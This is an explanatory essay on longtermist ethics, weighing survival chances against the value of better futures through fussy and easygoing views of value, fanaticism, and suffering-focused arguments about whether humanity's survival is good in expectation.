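A policy that settled the treatment of digital minds perfectly and permanently could therefore justify cutting the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.4. If humanity survived, the future would still have, on average, only a sixteenth of the maximum value, because the other four factors would be as uncertain as before. To reach even 0.9 of the maximum, five equal factors would each have to be about 0.98. A real reform that improves one factor therefore offers far less than the near-best future in the 60–40 lottery.

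The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and finm, turned this into an objection. If the value of the future is extremely fragile, society will still get many other factors wrong whatever anyone does, and the result will still be an extreme failure. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth is a tenfold improvement but adds almost nothing. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right, perhaps because better reasoning and bargaining lead people to correct their mistakes. In those worlds, the priority is to stop a catastrophe, such as a dictatorship with strange aims, from interrupting that process.

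Suppose someone thinks a surviving civilisation is equally likely to converge on a future worth 0.9 of the best possible one or to achieve only a ten-billionth of the best. A gamble that multiplied value by ten in the second, fragile case would raise average quality by about one part in a billion, so it could justify a fall in the chance of survival of only about the same proportion. Someone who considered only the fragile case would have accepted a 90% fall.

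MacAskill replied that the objection succeeds if there are a hundred factors but may fail if there are five. He suggested that people can do most good where value is a product of a fairly small number of factors, or where society has already got all but one factor right. In the toy model, solving the last factor adds 0.5 to average quality, sixteen times as much as solving the first. But a mistake about survival also destroys more value when only one factor is left to solve, so the acceptable risk doesn't rise.

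He also accepted part of Shulman's argument, agreeing that worlds deserve more weight if their future would be good because people come to the right moral views and act on them. He resisted giving more weight to worlds where the future would be good only because value has a low upper limit, since that requires comparing the stakes on rival moral theories. The same problem arises when choosing under moral uncertainty.

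Moorhouse added that factors could improve together. Making them more closely correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without raising the average of any single factor. If all five factors in the toy model always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times the average when they are independent. A gamble that achieved this could justify a fall in the probability of survival from 0.8 to 0.15. Perfect correlation is unrealistic, but better methods of moral reflection and fairer bargaining could improve decisions about digital minds, wellbeing and population at once. Under the product model, the case is therefore stronger for gambles on how a civilisation makes decisions than for gambles on any single decision.

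### When value grows with resources

The second argument for a low F doesn't depend on multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely a surviving civilisation would be to achieve more than half of the best feasible value if nobody tried any harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view of value fussy if this probability is very low, say below 1%, and more easygoing the higher it is. They then go through the main ways the greatest achievable value could depend on available resources.

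On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value they can produce. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Such views have an attractive feature called separability, meaning that each region of space and time adds to the total independently of what exists elsewhere, so the billionth happy planet is as valuable as the first. Anyone who denies this has to explain why the lives on that planet should count for less because of a distant civilisation its inhabitants will never meet.

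On linear views, even a very good future could fall far short of the best feasible one. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, if nobody else put the other galaxies to good use. Common-sense utopia, with most of its people around a single star out of about 10²², would achieve vastly less.

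Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, think a surviving civilisation will probably settle other star systems. If it spread through most of the accessible universe, it would no longer lack scale, and whether a linear view was still fussy would depend on how well the civilisation used its resources. They think the view would still be fussy because the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all the others. The best use might be a long-lived planetary civilisation, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Whatever it is, a linear view implies that we should make as many copies of it as possible. A universe full of free and happy people could then miss most of the achievable value because the same matter and energy could have produced much more if arranged differently.

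The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about scale. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers have "fat tails", with a few cases far above the rest, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the same of the value that resources can produce. A note in *Better Futures* adds that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially no value. Forethought's later *Beyond Existential Risk* warns against drawing conclusions from such facts. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes them. Any conclusion should depend on how good the likely uses are, and people will choose those uses for a reason.

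The later paper tests a stronger claim, called Extremity of the Best. The claim is that, excluding harmful and near-best uses, the ways future people are likely to use resources are on average less than a thousandth as good, per unit of resources, as the most efficient uses. Forethought is agnostic about this. A linear view can be fussy even if the claim is false, because most of the value is lost whenever typical uses are less than half as good as the best. But F would then be perhaps 0.3 or 0.4, which could justify only far smaller gambles than an F of a thousandth.

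Even a total utilitarian might not want every galaxy. If it is possible to produce infinite value, they might care mainly about the chance of doing so. A civilisation would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to that chance than the one before. Forethought thinks this view would still be fussy, since it would require the future to pursue a very specific and unusual project.

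Views on which value grows faster than resources favour gambling even more. Forethought calls them "ultra-fanatical", because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster. It sets them aside as very implausible.

### When value has a ceiling

Most people who reject these conclusions think that goodness has a limit. After some point, another billion happy people would make the world only slightly better, so a wonderful society around one star might already achieve most of what matters. Common-sense utopia would then have high value, and risking extinction for something larger would look foolish. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this objection works only if the limit takes a particular form, which has serious problems.

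If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the view would probably be linear in practice, and as fussy as other linear views. The universe is very large and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch, so doubling humanity's contribution would be almost exactly twice as good. The view would also violate separability, because how much it mattered to help someone today would depend on the happiness of ancient societies and distant aliens.

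To avoid this, the ceiling could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that someone with this view can prefer an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to have a value of 0 or 10. Humanity can add 5 in either case, giving totals of 5 and 15. Or it can take an option that adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 5 if the rest is worth 10, giving totals of 16 and 5. Both options have a 50% chance of a total of 5, but the second otherwise gives 16 instead of 15, so it is better for the universe. But if humanity's contribution can't count for much more than 5, adding 16 is barely better than adding 5, while subtracting 5 is a serious loss, so the view favours the first option.

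Many people will find this less troubling than the conclusions of a linear view. People can care about leaving the world better than they found it without caring how the total would rank among all possible universes. But accepting this means giving up the idea that the best action is the one that is best for everyone everywhere.

Which future is better also depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 2), which approaches a ceiling of 1, and x units of bad are worth −x/(x + 2). Future A contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad. Future B contains 5 units of good and nothing bad. One method is to apply the formulas to the good and the bad separately and add the results. A is then worth 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.5 and B is worth 0.71, so B is better. The other method is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula. A then has 9 units of good and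 is worth 0.82, while B is still worth 0.71, so A is better.

Summing good and bad separately makes a view extremely sensitive to anything bad in a large civilisation. Suppose common-sense utopia is just over halfway to the ceiling, and good and bad count equally. If a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars uses one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad, that is about one star system's worth of bad, enough to cancel more than half of the maximum good. The civilisation then gets less than half of the best feasible value, however well it uses everything else. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or if there is no limit to how bad things can be, an even smaller share would have the same effect.

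Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore call the view fussy, but it doesn't favour every gamble that a linear view favours. Their calculation assumes that common-sense utopia, where there is very little suffering, already has more than half of the achievable value. If it has 80% of that value, someone with this view should keep it and refuse the 60–40 lottery. They have reason to gamble if the alternative is a vast civilisation with a small proportion of misery, because its value could be close to zero. A small and peaceful society would be nearly as good as anything could be.

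A commenter called OscarD objected that if goods and bads are summed separately, it isn't clear what the units should be. A happy life with a few painful days contains both good and bad if one counts moments, but is simply good if one counts whole lives. The same civilisation could then be excellent or mediocre depending on an apparently arbitrary choice of unit.

Summing jointly avoids giving too much weight to tiny amounts of bad, and the resulting view is easygoing. Its weakness is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". If a future contains millions of galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, the whole is no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star makes the net amount of good the same as in that utopia alone, so the whole future counts as mostly great. It seems absurd that one star should make so much difference.

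To avoid scale tipping, OscarD proposed that the value of a future could be the average wellbeing of its inhabitants multiplied by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. One more happy star system among millions of galaxies would hardly affect the average or the population, so it couldn't greatly change the value of the whole. MacAskill recognised this as a version of a theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and agreed that it avoids the problem. He replied that it still has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, that it violates separability, and that it probably makes early extinction look good. The last objection applies to many views that put a low limit on how good a future can be and no limit on how bad, and it belongs with the case for suffering-focused views.

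Adding a floor also causes problems. On a view that sums happiness and suffering separately, once a terrible world is close to the floor, a vast amount of extra suffering makes it hardly any worse, so a little happiness could justify adding that suffering. On a view that sums them jointly, someone in such a world should accept a 50-50 gamble between adding any amount of suffering and adding enough happiness to cancel what is already there. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views form a narrow group with several implausible features. That summary of the objections is fair, but a linear view also has implausible features, and the main one concerns gambles.

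### Whether refusing the gamble counts as evidence

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so the claim that the best future is far better than common-sense utopia isn't a separate reason to gamble for it. A person who thinks carefully about the gamble and still finds the guarantee better therefore has a reason to reject the fussy view. The strength of that reason depends on how reliable their judgement is.

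MacAskill and finm describe a case where their intuitions conflict with their own view. Humanity can either have common-sense utopia for certain, or accept a 90% risk of dying out a few centuries from now for a 10% chance of the best future it could achieve. Their intuitions strongly favour the utopia. People who refuse a gamble with immediate extinction may be thinking mainly of the victims, but this extinction would come too late to kill anyone alive today, so the refusal seems to reflect a judgement about the value of the futures themselves.

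They conclude that the intuition is mistaken because of the arguments about moral catastrophe and the structure of value. The argument about moral catastrophe doesn't apply very well here, because someone can admit that common-sense utopia may contain a hidden moral error and still doubt that the error destroys 90% of its value. The argument about the structure of value is stronger, because someone who refuses the gamble has to either accept some kind of ceiling, with one or more of the problems above, or abandon the kind of expected-value reasoning that defines the scale.

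Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain why the intuition might mislead. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they could get one more thing, then get it and find that they want something else. Similarly, people living in a future that seems ideal to us might find that a great deal was still missing. People also respond poorly to scale. Studies of charitable giving find that what people will pay often depends little on how many others it would help. If that is irrational, the same insensitivity may distort how they compare a future of a hundred billion people with one of trillions. These explanations make the intuition less reliable, but they don't show that the opposite is true.

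Simpler choices about a single life avoid some of the difficulty. Forethought reports that, in straw polls, people are generally unwilling to take a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Taken at face value, this means they don't think such a life would be even twice as good as their current one. Forethought gives no figures for the polls and notes that a plain desire not to die might explain the answers.

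It then describes two choices that remove the threat of death. In both, one option is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life so far. In the first case, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years with no net wellbeing, which on average you would neither prefer to unconsciousness nor want to avoid. In the second case, the alternative is a guaranteed three days of the best possible experience, a little under a thousandth of the ten years, with no net wellbeing for the rest. Forethought thinks that ten years as good as your best experiences so far is intuitively the better option in both cases, or that the answer is at least unclear.

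The three-day choice is more revealing because it involves no risk. Someone who refuses the 0.1% chance might just dislike gambling. If they also turn down the three days, caution about risk can't explain that, and a natural explanation is that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. They might instead care about the shape of a life, and think three days of ecstasy followed by years of emptiness is a poor one. Even so, turning down the three days is some evidence against extreme differences in value.

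Reports of extraordinary experiences suggest the opposite. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky described a few seconds of happiness around his epileptic seizures for which one might give up ten years of life. Taken literally, this would make those seconds tens of millions of times more valuable than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. In a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, which Forethought cites as preliminary, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This fits a distribution with fat tails, but a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand, and the result depends on people's ability to put numbers on memories.

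Research on perception gives some support to the view that the differences are smaller. Under Weber–Fechner laws, a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light or sound's physical intensity adds roughly the same amount to how intense it seems. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. If so, ever larger amounts of a pleasant thing would bring only modest increases in pleasure. Forethought replies that the law might hold within one kind of experience while different kinds still differ enormously. Cuddling your new baby may be far better than any dessert, even if cuddling twins doesn't feel twice as good as cuddling one child.

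All of this evidence comes from human beings, who didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal that is killed loses its entire chance of having descendants within minutes, and nothing can improve its chances by as much in so short a time. That may be why we feel agony more easily than rapture. Other kinds of mind might have joys as intense as our worst pain, and we might be unable to imagine them. This is a good reason to distrust our answers to the three-day choice, but we can't use it to estimate how much better those joys would be.

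The evidence is also mostly about pleasure, and there is even less evidence to use if other things matter. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. None of the evidence bears on scale, either. Someone who thinks that every happy life is about equally good can still hold a linear view, and would then prefer a small chance of filling the universe with such lives to a guarantee of a hundred billion of them at any one time.

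### Tiny chances of enormous value

That last preference leads to a problem called fanaticism, the willingness to give up a certain and very large good for a tiny chance of an enormously larger one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, if common-sense utopia makes good use of one star system and the best future makes equally good use of 10²², the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times better. It would remain better until the chance of success fell below one in 10²².

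Forethought notes that a person can combine a linear view with a moral rule against staking everything on a tiny chance. The rule removes some of the danger, but the linear view still ranks the gamble very highly, and that ranking seems wrong in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this problem as one of the main reasons to think that value has a ceiling.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a forum question-and-answer session with Moorhouse, a reader asked whether aiming for a narrow target had the same fault. If a near-best future is as hard to reach as the series claims, most attempts will probably miss it. The reader compared society to a ship and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters, even if it never reaches the perfect island.

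A fussy view doesn't require anyone to aim for a near-perfect future. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 90% to 100%, so a cautious reform that doubles the value of a mediocre future can easily be better than a desperate attempt at perfection. The view leads to fanaticism only when the reform's gains are tiny compared with the value of a near-perfect future. A linear view implies that this is true of any improvement confined to one solar system.

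Moorhouse warned in the thread that the scale can mislead. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be far better than the world today, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real, even though the number makes it sound barren. He also described a view on which a future is great as long as one's own part of the universe is as one wants it and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. He thinks this view may be harder to defend than it looks but isn't "totally doomed". Anyone who holds it has little reason to risk a good future for a larger one.

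Someone can refuse the 0.001% chance and still accept the 60–40 lottery if they give common-sense utopia an intermediate value. Suppose that a civilisation x times the size of common-sense utopia, and just as good in other ways, has a value of x/(x + 4). Common-sense utopia then has a value of 0.2, which makes it worse than the lottery but far better than the 0.001% chance.

But a view like this would rarely justify a large gamble in practice. A civilisation 36 times the size of common-sense utopia would have a value of 0.9, so any peaceful society that settled a few dozen stars would be near-best. Its members wouldn't have to use those stars very well, since they could make up for waste by settling more. The lottery would be worth taking only if the safe future had to stay small forever.

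## Why suffering-focused views make extinction look less bad

Accepting a lower chance of survival is a sacrifice only if survival is worth having. We have assumed so far that F, the expected value of the future without a catastrophe, is low but positive. If F is negative, a higher chance of survival, S, makes S × F more negative.

Suppose S is 0.8 and F is −0.05. The future then has an expected value of −0.04, and removing all risk of catastrophe would lower it to −0.05. The break-even rule no longer works in its earlier form, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. A plan that improved F from −0.05 to −0.04 would be worth taking at any chance of survival, and a lower chance would make the plan better.

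This sounds less absurd given that the model would count even a regime that tortured trillions of beings for a billion years as survival. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk.

Writers have debated at length whether F is positive. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction does good on most consequentialist views. In a critique of their paper, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the case for preventing extinction is much less secure than it looks, especially for people who give special weight to suffering, though he doesn't claim that preventing it does harm on every view. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who also wrote a critique, recommend DiGiovanni's.

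### How F can fall below zero

The simplest way to get a negative F is to give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose a surviving civilisation would produce, on average, 0.12 units of happiness and 0.02 units of suffering, on a scale where the best feasible future contains 1 unit of happiness and no suffering. F is then 0.12 − 0.02w, where w is the weight on suffering.

| Weight on suffering | F | Expected value if S = 0.8 | Expected value if S = 0.9 |
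|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.08 | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| 20 | −0.28 | −0.224 | −0.252 |

This future contains six times as much happiness as suffering, so its overall value turns negative when suffering is given more than six times the weight of happiness. Making survival more likely is therefore good at weights below 6 and bad at weights above it. All the views in the table assume the same future.

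A weight of 6 is hard to interpret, though. It implies that six hours of joy make up for one hour of equally intense misery, but no instrument can measure whether a joy and a misery are equally intense. Two people who seem to disagree about how much suffering matters may only be measuring it differently.

Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Aaron Bergman, one of the critics in the Pilz group, imagines a perfectly rational being who cares only about his own happiness and makes no errors in judging it. Bergman thinks this being would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, no matter how great or long-lasting the happiness he got in return. If so, Bergman thinks we should trust the intuition that some harms can't be outweighed, unless a compelling argument shows otherwise.

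The writer Holden Karnofsky has defended the opposite view with an example in which people accept a one in 100 million chance of a senseless early death for a modest benefit. Bergman replies that an early death mainly takes away something good, so we can't infer much about torture from our willingness to risk it. This objection is fair, but people also run small risks of agonising deaths every time they drive. They might be making a mistake, or they might not believe that agony outweighs everything else.

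A view like Bergman's doesn't fit on the scale used so far. If nothing can compensate for torture, no odds make a gamble between an excellent future and a future with torture exactly as good as extinction, so F has no numerical value. The view still implies that survival is worse than extinction if it adds any chance of such suffering, however small.

That also means preferring a dull, safe world to one that is almost perfect but carries a one in a trillion risk of a single unbearable experience. DiGiovanni acknowledges the problem and replies that ordinary expected-value reasoning is just as vulnerable to tiny probabilities. It can favour a world of pure agony with a tiny chance of one brief, unimaginably good experience over a world with any number of wonderful lives. The two problems are alike, but that doesn't make either conclusion easier to accept.

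F can also be negative for someone who gives suffering no extra weight, if bad futures are likely enough. DiGiovanni's main argument here is that good things are more complicated than bad ones. Many people think that a good future needs happiness together with freedom, variety and real relationships, but that pain is bad on its own. The philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the intuition with a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which seems good but not very good, and a world of only intense physical pain, which seems vastly worse than nothing.

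This matters for the multiplicative view, which otherwise makes a strong case for gambling. In the toy model with five factors, the value of the future averages about 0.03 before subtracting suffering, because failure on any one factor removes most of the value. Suffering needn't depend on those factors, and if it averages 0.05, F is about −0.02 when good and bad get equal weight. An ordinary surviving future can therefore be worse than extinction because of the same fragility that makes an excellent future worth gambling for.

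The argument is weaker for someone who thinks simple pleasures cancel simple pains. On that view, a future full of mindless bliss may fall short of its potential, but the bliss still helps offset any suffering.

### Whether happiness can make up for any amount of suffering

The case for giving suffering special priority rests largely on the implications of not doing so. Suppose one world has a large population whose lives are wonderful and free of suffering. In a second world, a much larger population suffers without relief, and an even larger one has lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism ranks the second world higher if the barely good lives are numerous enough. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

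Giving suffering moderately more weight than happiness doesn't avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much, ten times as many barely good lives lead to the same result. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the example supports views on which no amount of good can make up for enough extreme suffering. He proposes the principle that a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers is never worse than a world containing any number of beings who experience nothing but misery.

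Andreas Mogensen, in *The Weight of Suffering*, sets out a more formal argument with a similar conclusion. It has two main premises:

- Enough terrible lives are worse than any number of lives that are only slightly not worth living.
- Adding happy people makes the world worse if enough people whose lives are not worth living come with them.

Adding a happy population of any size would make things worse if enough slightly bad lives were added with it. A large enough group of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, so adding that group with the happy population would be worse still. Since this is true however large the happy population is, no amount of happiness can compensate for those terrible lives.

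Mogensen examines the difficulties with both accepting and rejecting this conclusion. A total utilitarian will reject the premise about terrible lives, and must then say that, however many people are in agony, some larger number of lives that are barely not worth living would be even worse. Many find that hard to believe, though others find it harder to believe that the agony of a limited group could outweigh happiness across every galaxy. Neither side has an argument that would persuade someone already convinced of the other view.

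Explaining away intuitions doesn't settle the question, because it can be done to both sides. People grasp large numbers badly, so they may fail to appreciate how much happiness an enormous civilisation would contain. But evolution would also favour the belief that life is worth its pains, since a species that thought otherwise would leave fewer descendants. DiGiovanni adds that when people accept pain for the sake of something good, the good thing often relieves or prevents other suffering, so these choices may not show that happiness compensates for pain. He concedes that some biases favour his own side, for example because humans can suffer more deeply than they can rejoice.

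If some suffering is beyond compensation, forecasts of the far future matter less than one might expect. Any long human future will almost certainly include at least a few unbearable lives, so someone who thinks a single such life outweighs every good can prefer a universe without sentient life even if they don't expect torture on a vast scale. Mogensen's argument supports a weaker conclusion, since it might take a very large number of terrible lives before no amount of happiness could offset them.

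### A ceiling on goodness without a floor on badness

A view that gives suffering no special priority at small scales can still favour extinction if it puts a low limit on how good things can get and no limit on how bad they can get. Many people hold both beliefs without having thought about the combination.

Forethought supports the view that there is no limit to how bad a future can be by imagining a hellish counterpart to common-sense utopia. In this hell, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. Someone can let this happen, or they can build a technology that will either painlessly end civilisation before the hell begins or make the hell ten times as large. If ten times the population is ten times as bad, the technology is worth building only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (Forethought's text applies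 that 10% to the chance of the painless ending, which appears to be a slip.) Making the hell much larger does seem to make it much worse, even though a much larger utopia may not seem much better than a smaller one. However bad a hell is, making it bigger could make it twice as bad.

Now suppose that common-sense utopia, which fills about one star system, is close to the ceiling and has a value of about 1. Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a star system devoted to misery is at least as bad as common-sense utopia is good, the worst future has a value of −10²² or lower. Let q be the chance of that future if humanity survives, and assume that every other future is perfect. The expected value of survival is then at most

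(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²².

This is negative whenever q is more than about one in 10²², which is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. Nobody could be confident that the chance of something so poorly understood is that low. With q at one in a million, the worst future would outweigh the best by a factor of 10¹⁶.

Raising the ceiling on how good a future can be does little to make survival look better. If a future could be up to a million times as good as common-sense utopia, the worst future would still be 10¹⁶ times as bad as the best one is good, and a one in 10¹⁶ chance of the worst future would be enough to make survival bad in expectation. On a linear view with no ceiling, by contrast, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, about 10²² times as good as common-sense utopia, if the same resources can produce as much good as bad. Whether survival is good in expectation then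 depends mainly on whether very good or very bad futures are more likely.

Forethought uses this result against people who defend Maxipok by arguing that goodness has an upper limit. If they also think that badness has no limit, their view may favour extinction, which Maxipok is meant to prevent. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that the views on which a near-best future is easiest to reach seem unusually likely to favour extinction.

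An unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a view, and someone who cares deeply about suffering might accept it. A stronger objection is that a ceiling without a floor still allows fanaticism about bad outcomes. People often adopt a ceiling to avoid giving up a certain good for a minute chance of something enormously good. Without a floor, they have to give up humanity's survival because of a minute chance of something terrible.

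### Whether a surviving civilisation would do more good than harm

People who accept neither extreme have to estimate how much happiness and suffering the future will contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if humanity spread through space much as it is now. They think most human lives are worth living, but for every human there are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish, and most farmed animals probably have bad lives because of the conditions they live in. Insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least a hundred million to one, and most die soon after they are born.

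The total therefore depends on how much small animals count. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weight each creature by its number of neurons, their model gives a positive result because happy humans dominate the total. The result is negative if they use the square root of that number, since a brain with a million times as many neurons then counts for only a thousand times as much, and small wild animals matter far more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz present their figures as low-confidence guesses, and the model can't support much confidence either way because the sign of its result depends on the choice of weighting.

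Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on what our descendants will want. Future people might share the values we would hold after long reflection, care about things we regard as neutral, or value exactly what we think bad. They think the last possibility is very unlikely, because hardly any of the countless ways to differ from us involve wanting the exact opposite. If some future people create minds designed for bliss and very few create minds designed for agony, powerful technology should produce much more happiness than misery.

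Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that unintended harm is the greater danger. Factory farmers, for example, don't wish to hurt animals, but they do so to produce cheap meat. Future people might create sentient digital workers or simulated minds and be just as indifferent to their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even slight concern could do a lot of good, because people who design minds can choose to make them happy, and minds designed to feel bliss could produce far more happiness than a digital worker would produce happiness or suffering.

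DiGiovanni doubts that the convenient option will so reliably be the kind one. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. People may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with farmed hens. Selection will also tend to favour values that are good at spreading, and these may favour creating more life whether or not it goes well.

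His objection is stronger for people with suffering-focused views. Even if our descendants refine the values most of us hold now, those values may lead them to create vast numbers of lives and accept that some will be miserable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz show, at most, that intended happiness will exceed accidental misery, which isn't enough if happiness can't compensate for misery. They largely agree, and conclude that only relatively strong suffering-focused views make human settlement of space look bad in itself. They then argue that extinction might be worse even on those views, because the universe might not stay empty or free of suffering.

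If humans die out, another species from Earth, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle the same part of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their values to be further from ours than our descendants' values would be. This matters more to pessimists than to optimists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else would take our place. A pessimist who values human settlement at −1 and settlement by others at −2 should value survival, compared with extinction, at −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4 instead of −1. An optimist who values them at 1 and 0.5 should value survival at 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 1.

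DiGiovanni calculates how much worse than us a new species on Earth or aliens would have to be, if they might settle space in our place, for a pessimist to favor preventing human extinction. Let p be the probability that they settle space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse than us they would be. Preventing extinction is then better only if x is greater than 1/p. If p is 30%, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess, they would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. A new species might also need millions of years to develop technology, and aliens might arrive billions of years later, so they would reach less of space than we could. If they reached half as much, they would have to be more than 6.7 times as bad.

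Humans have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and to some animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. We have only one technological species to study, so nobody can say whether that record is better than average. DiGiovanni very tentatively thinks it plausible that an AI with no human values would cause slightly less suffering than we would.

Suffering might also exist already, on Earth or elsewhere. If humans disappeared and other animals survived, nobody would be left to help those that starve or are eaten alive by parasites. DiGiovanni regards wild animals as one of the strongest reasons for someone with a suffering-focused view to want humanity to survive. But many people object to interfering with nature, and future settlers might take wildlife with them to other planets. He notes that even a one in a million chance of filling a million Earth-sized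 planets with animals adds, on average, one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering. Extinction could remove at most the wild animal suffering on Earth, and only if the animals died out too.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also hope that our descendants would rescue suffering beings on other planets. Their rough estimate assumes that future people will devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse on reflection as to directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni lowers this ratio to at most 10 to 1, because help that increases the number of living beings could also increase extreme suffering. This change alone reverses the estimate's result, so that human survival creates more suffering than it relieves.

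A conclusion that depends on whether a guess is 40 or 10 can't justify much in either direction. One member of the Pilz group tried to make the strongest case against preventing extinction, but still concluded that preventing it was probably good, because the most extreme futures dominate the average and a powerful AI that deliberately maximised misery was hard to imagine. That reasoning is reasonable for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but it won't persuade someone who thinks nothing can compensate for the suffering in excellent futures.

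### Gambling on extinction and gambling on misery

People with suffering-focused views mind extinction least, but they may be the least willing to accept a higher risk of it for a better chance at an excellent future. This is because most attempts to reach such a future involve large populations and powerful new technology, which also make it possible to create suffering on a huge scale.

If the excellent future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the 60–40 lottery is worth 0.6, and someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.2 should take it. If one percentage point of probability moves from extinction to a terrible future worth −1, the lottery is still worth 0.59. If the terrible future is worth −40, the lottery is worth 0.2, the same as the utopia. If it is worth −100, the lottery is worth −0.4, which is worse than certain extinction.

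People who reject this altered lottery do so because it adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a terrible future, which for them outweighs the lottery's whole advantage over common-sense utopia. The risk of extinction isn't their reason, since it is slightly lower than before, at 39% instead of 40%. On a suffering-focused view, it can therefore be right to accept a higher risk of extinction for a quieter, kinder world but wrong to accept the same increase for a grander one.

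On stricter views, where only suffering counts, extinction is the best outcome in the original lottery and the excellent future is probably the worst. By this standard, a peaceful society around one star is slightly bad, because some of its members will still suffer. A magnificent civilisation across 10²² stars is probably much worse, because even a tiny rate of suffering would add up to an enormous amount.

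Two gambles can have the same F even if only one of them could lead to a bad future. Suppose every surviving future is worth 0.1 in the first case, while in the second, half are worth 0.7 and half are worth −0.5. F is 0.1 in both cases, so the break-even rule gives the same result for both. But if suffering counts double, and the bad futures contain only suffering while the others contain none, the value of the bad futures falls to −1. F then falls to −0.15 in the second case but stays at 0.1 in the first. Anyone who might give suffering extra weight needs to know how bad the bad futures are before deciding how much extinction risk to accept.

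How humanity dies out also matters. A pandemic that killed only people would leave wild animals to suffer as they do now, whereas the destruction of all complex life would end the suffering on Earth, though not any elsewhere. People who want to avoid suffering have no reason to treat these events as equivalent, even though both reduce S by the same amount.

### Why most suffering-focused writers oppose raising the risk

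If F is negative, making extinction more likely seems like an improvement. Readers of this debate have asked why anyone who believes that should merely work on other things rather than try to raise the risk, given how much is at stake. DiGiovanni argues against any active attempt to raise it, for several reasons that apply even if extinction would be good in itself.

One reason for suffering-focused altruists not to work toward extinction is that most people want humanity to survive. Anyone who worked against that wish would make enemies of nearly everybody, and everyone else who cares about suffering would share the blame. Preventing s-risks will probably require safeguards on new technology and agreements between groups that distrust each other, and nobody would negotiate these with a movement that wanted humanity to go extinct. DiGiovanni also thinks altruists should cooperate with people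 whose values differ from their own, with both sides making concessions.

An attempt to cause extinction would also most likely cause a lesser catastrophe instead, because far more disasters kill many people than kill everyone. The survivors might become crueller, or fight over powerful technology with fewer rules to restrain them. DiGiovanni admits that a collapse could delay the technology that makes astronomical suffering possible, but he still thinks preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation may be worthwhile.

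Moral uncertainty is another reason not to help end humanity, because someone who did so couldn't undo it if they later changed their mind. Most moral traditions would also condemn helping to end humanity, whatever the balance of happiness and suffering, but they don't condemn choosing to reduce suffering instead of working to prevent extinction, which is the choice DiGiovanni defends.

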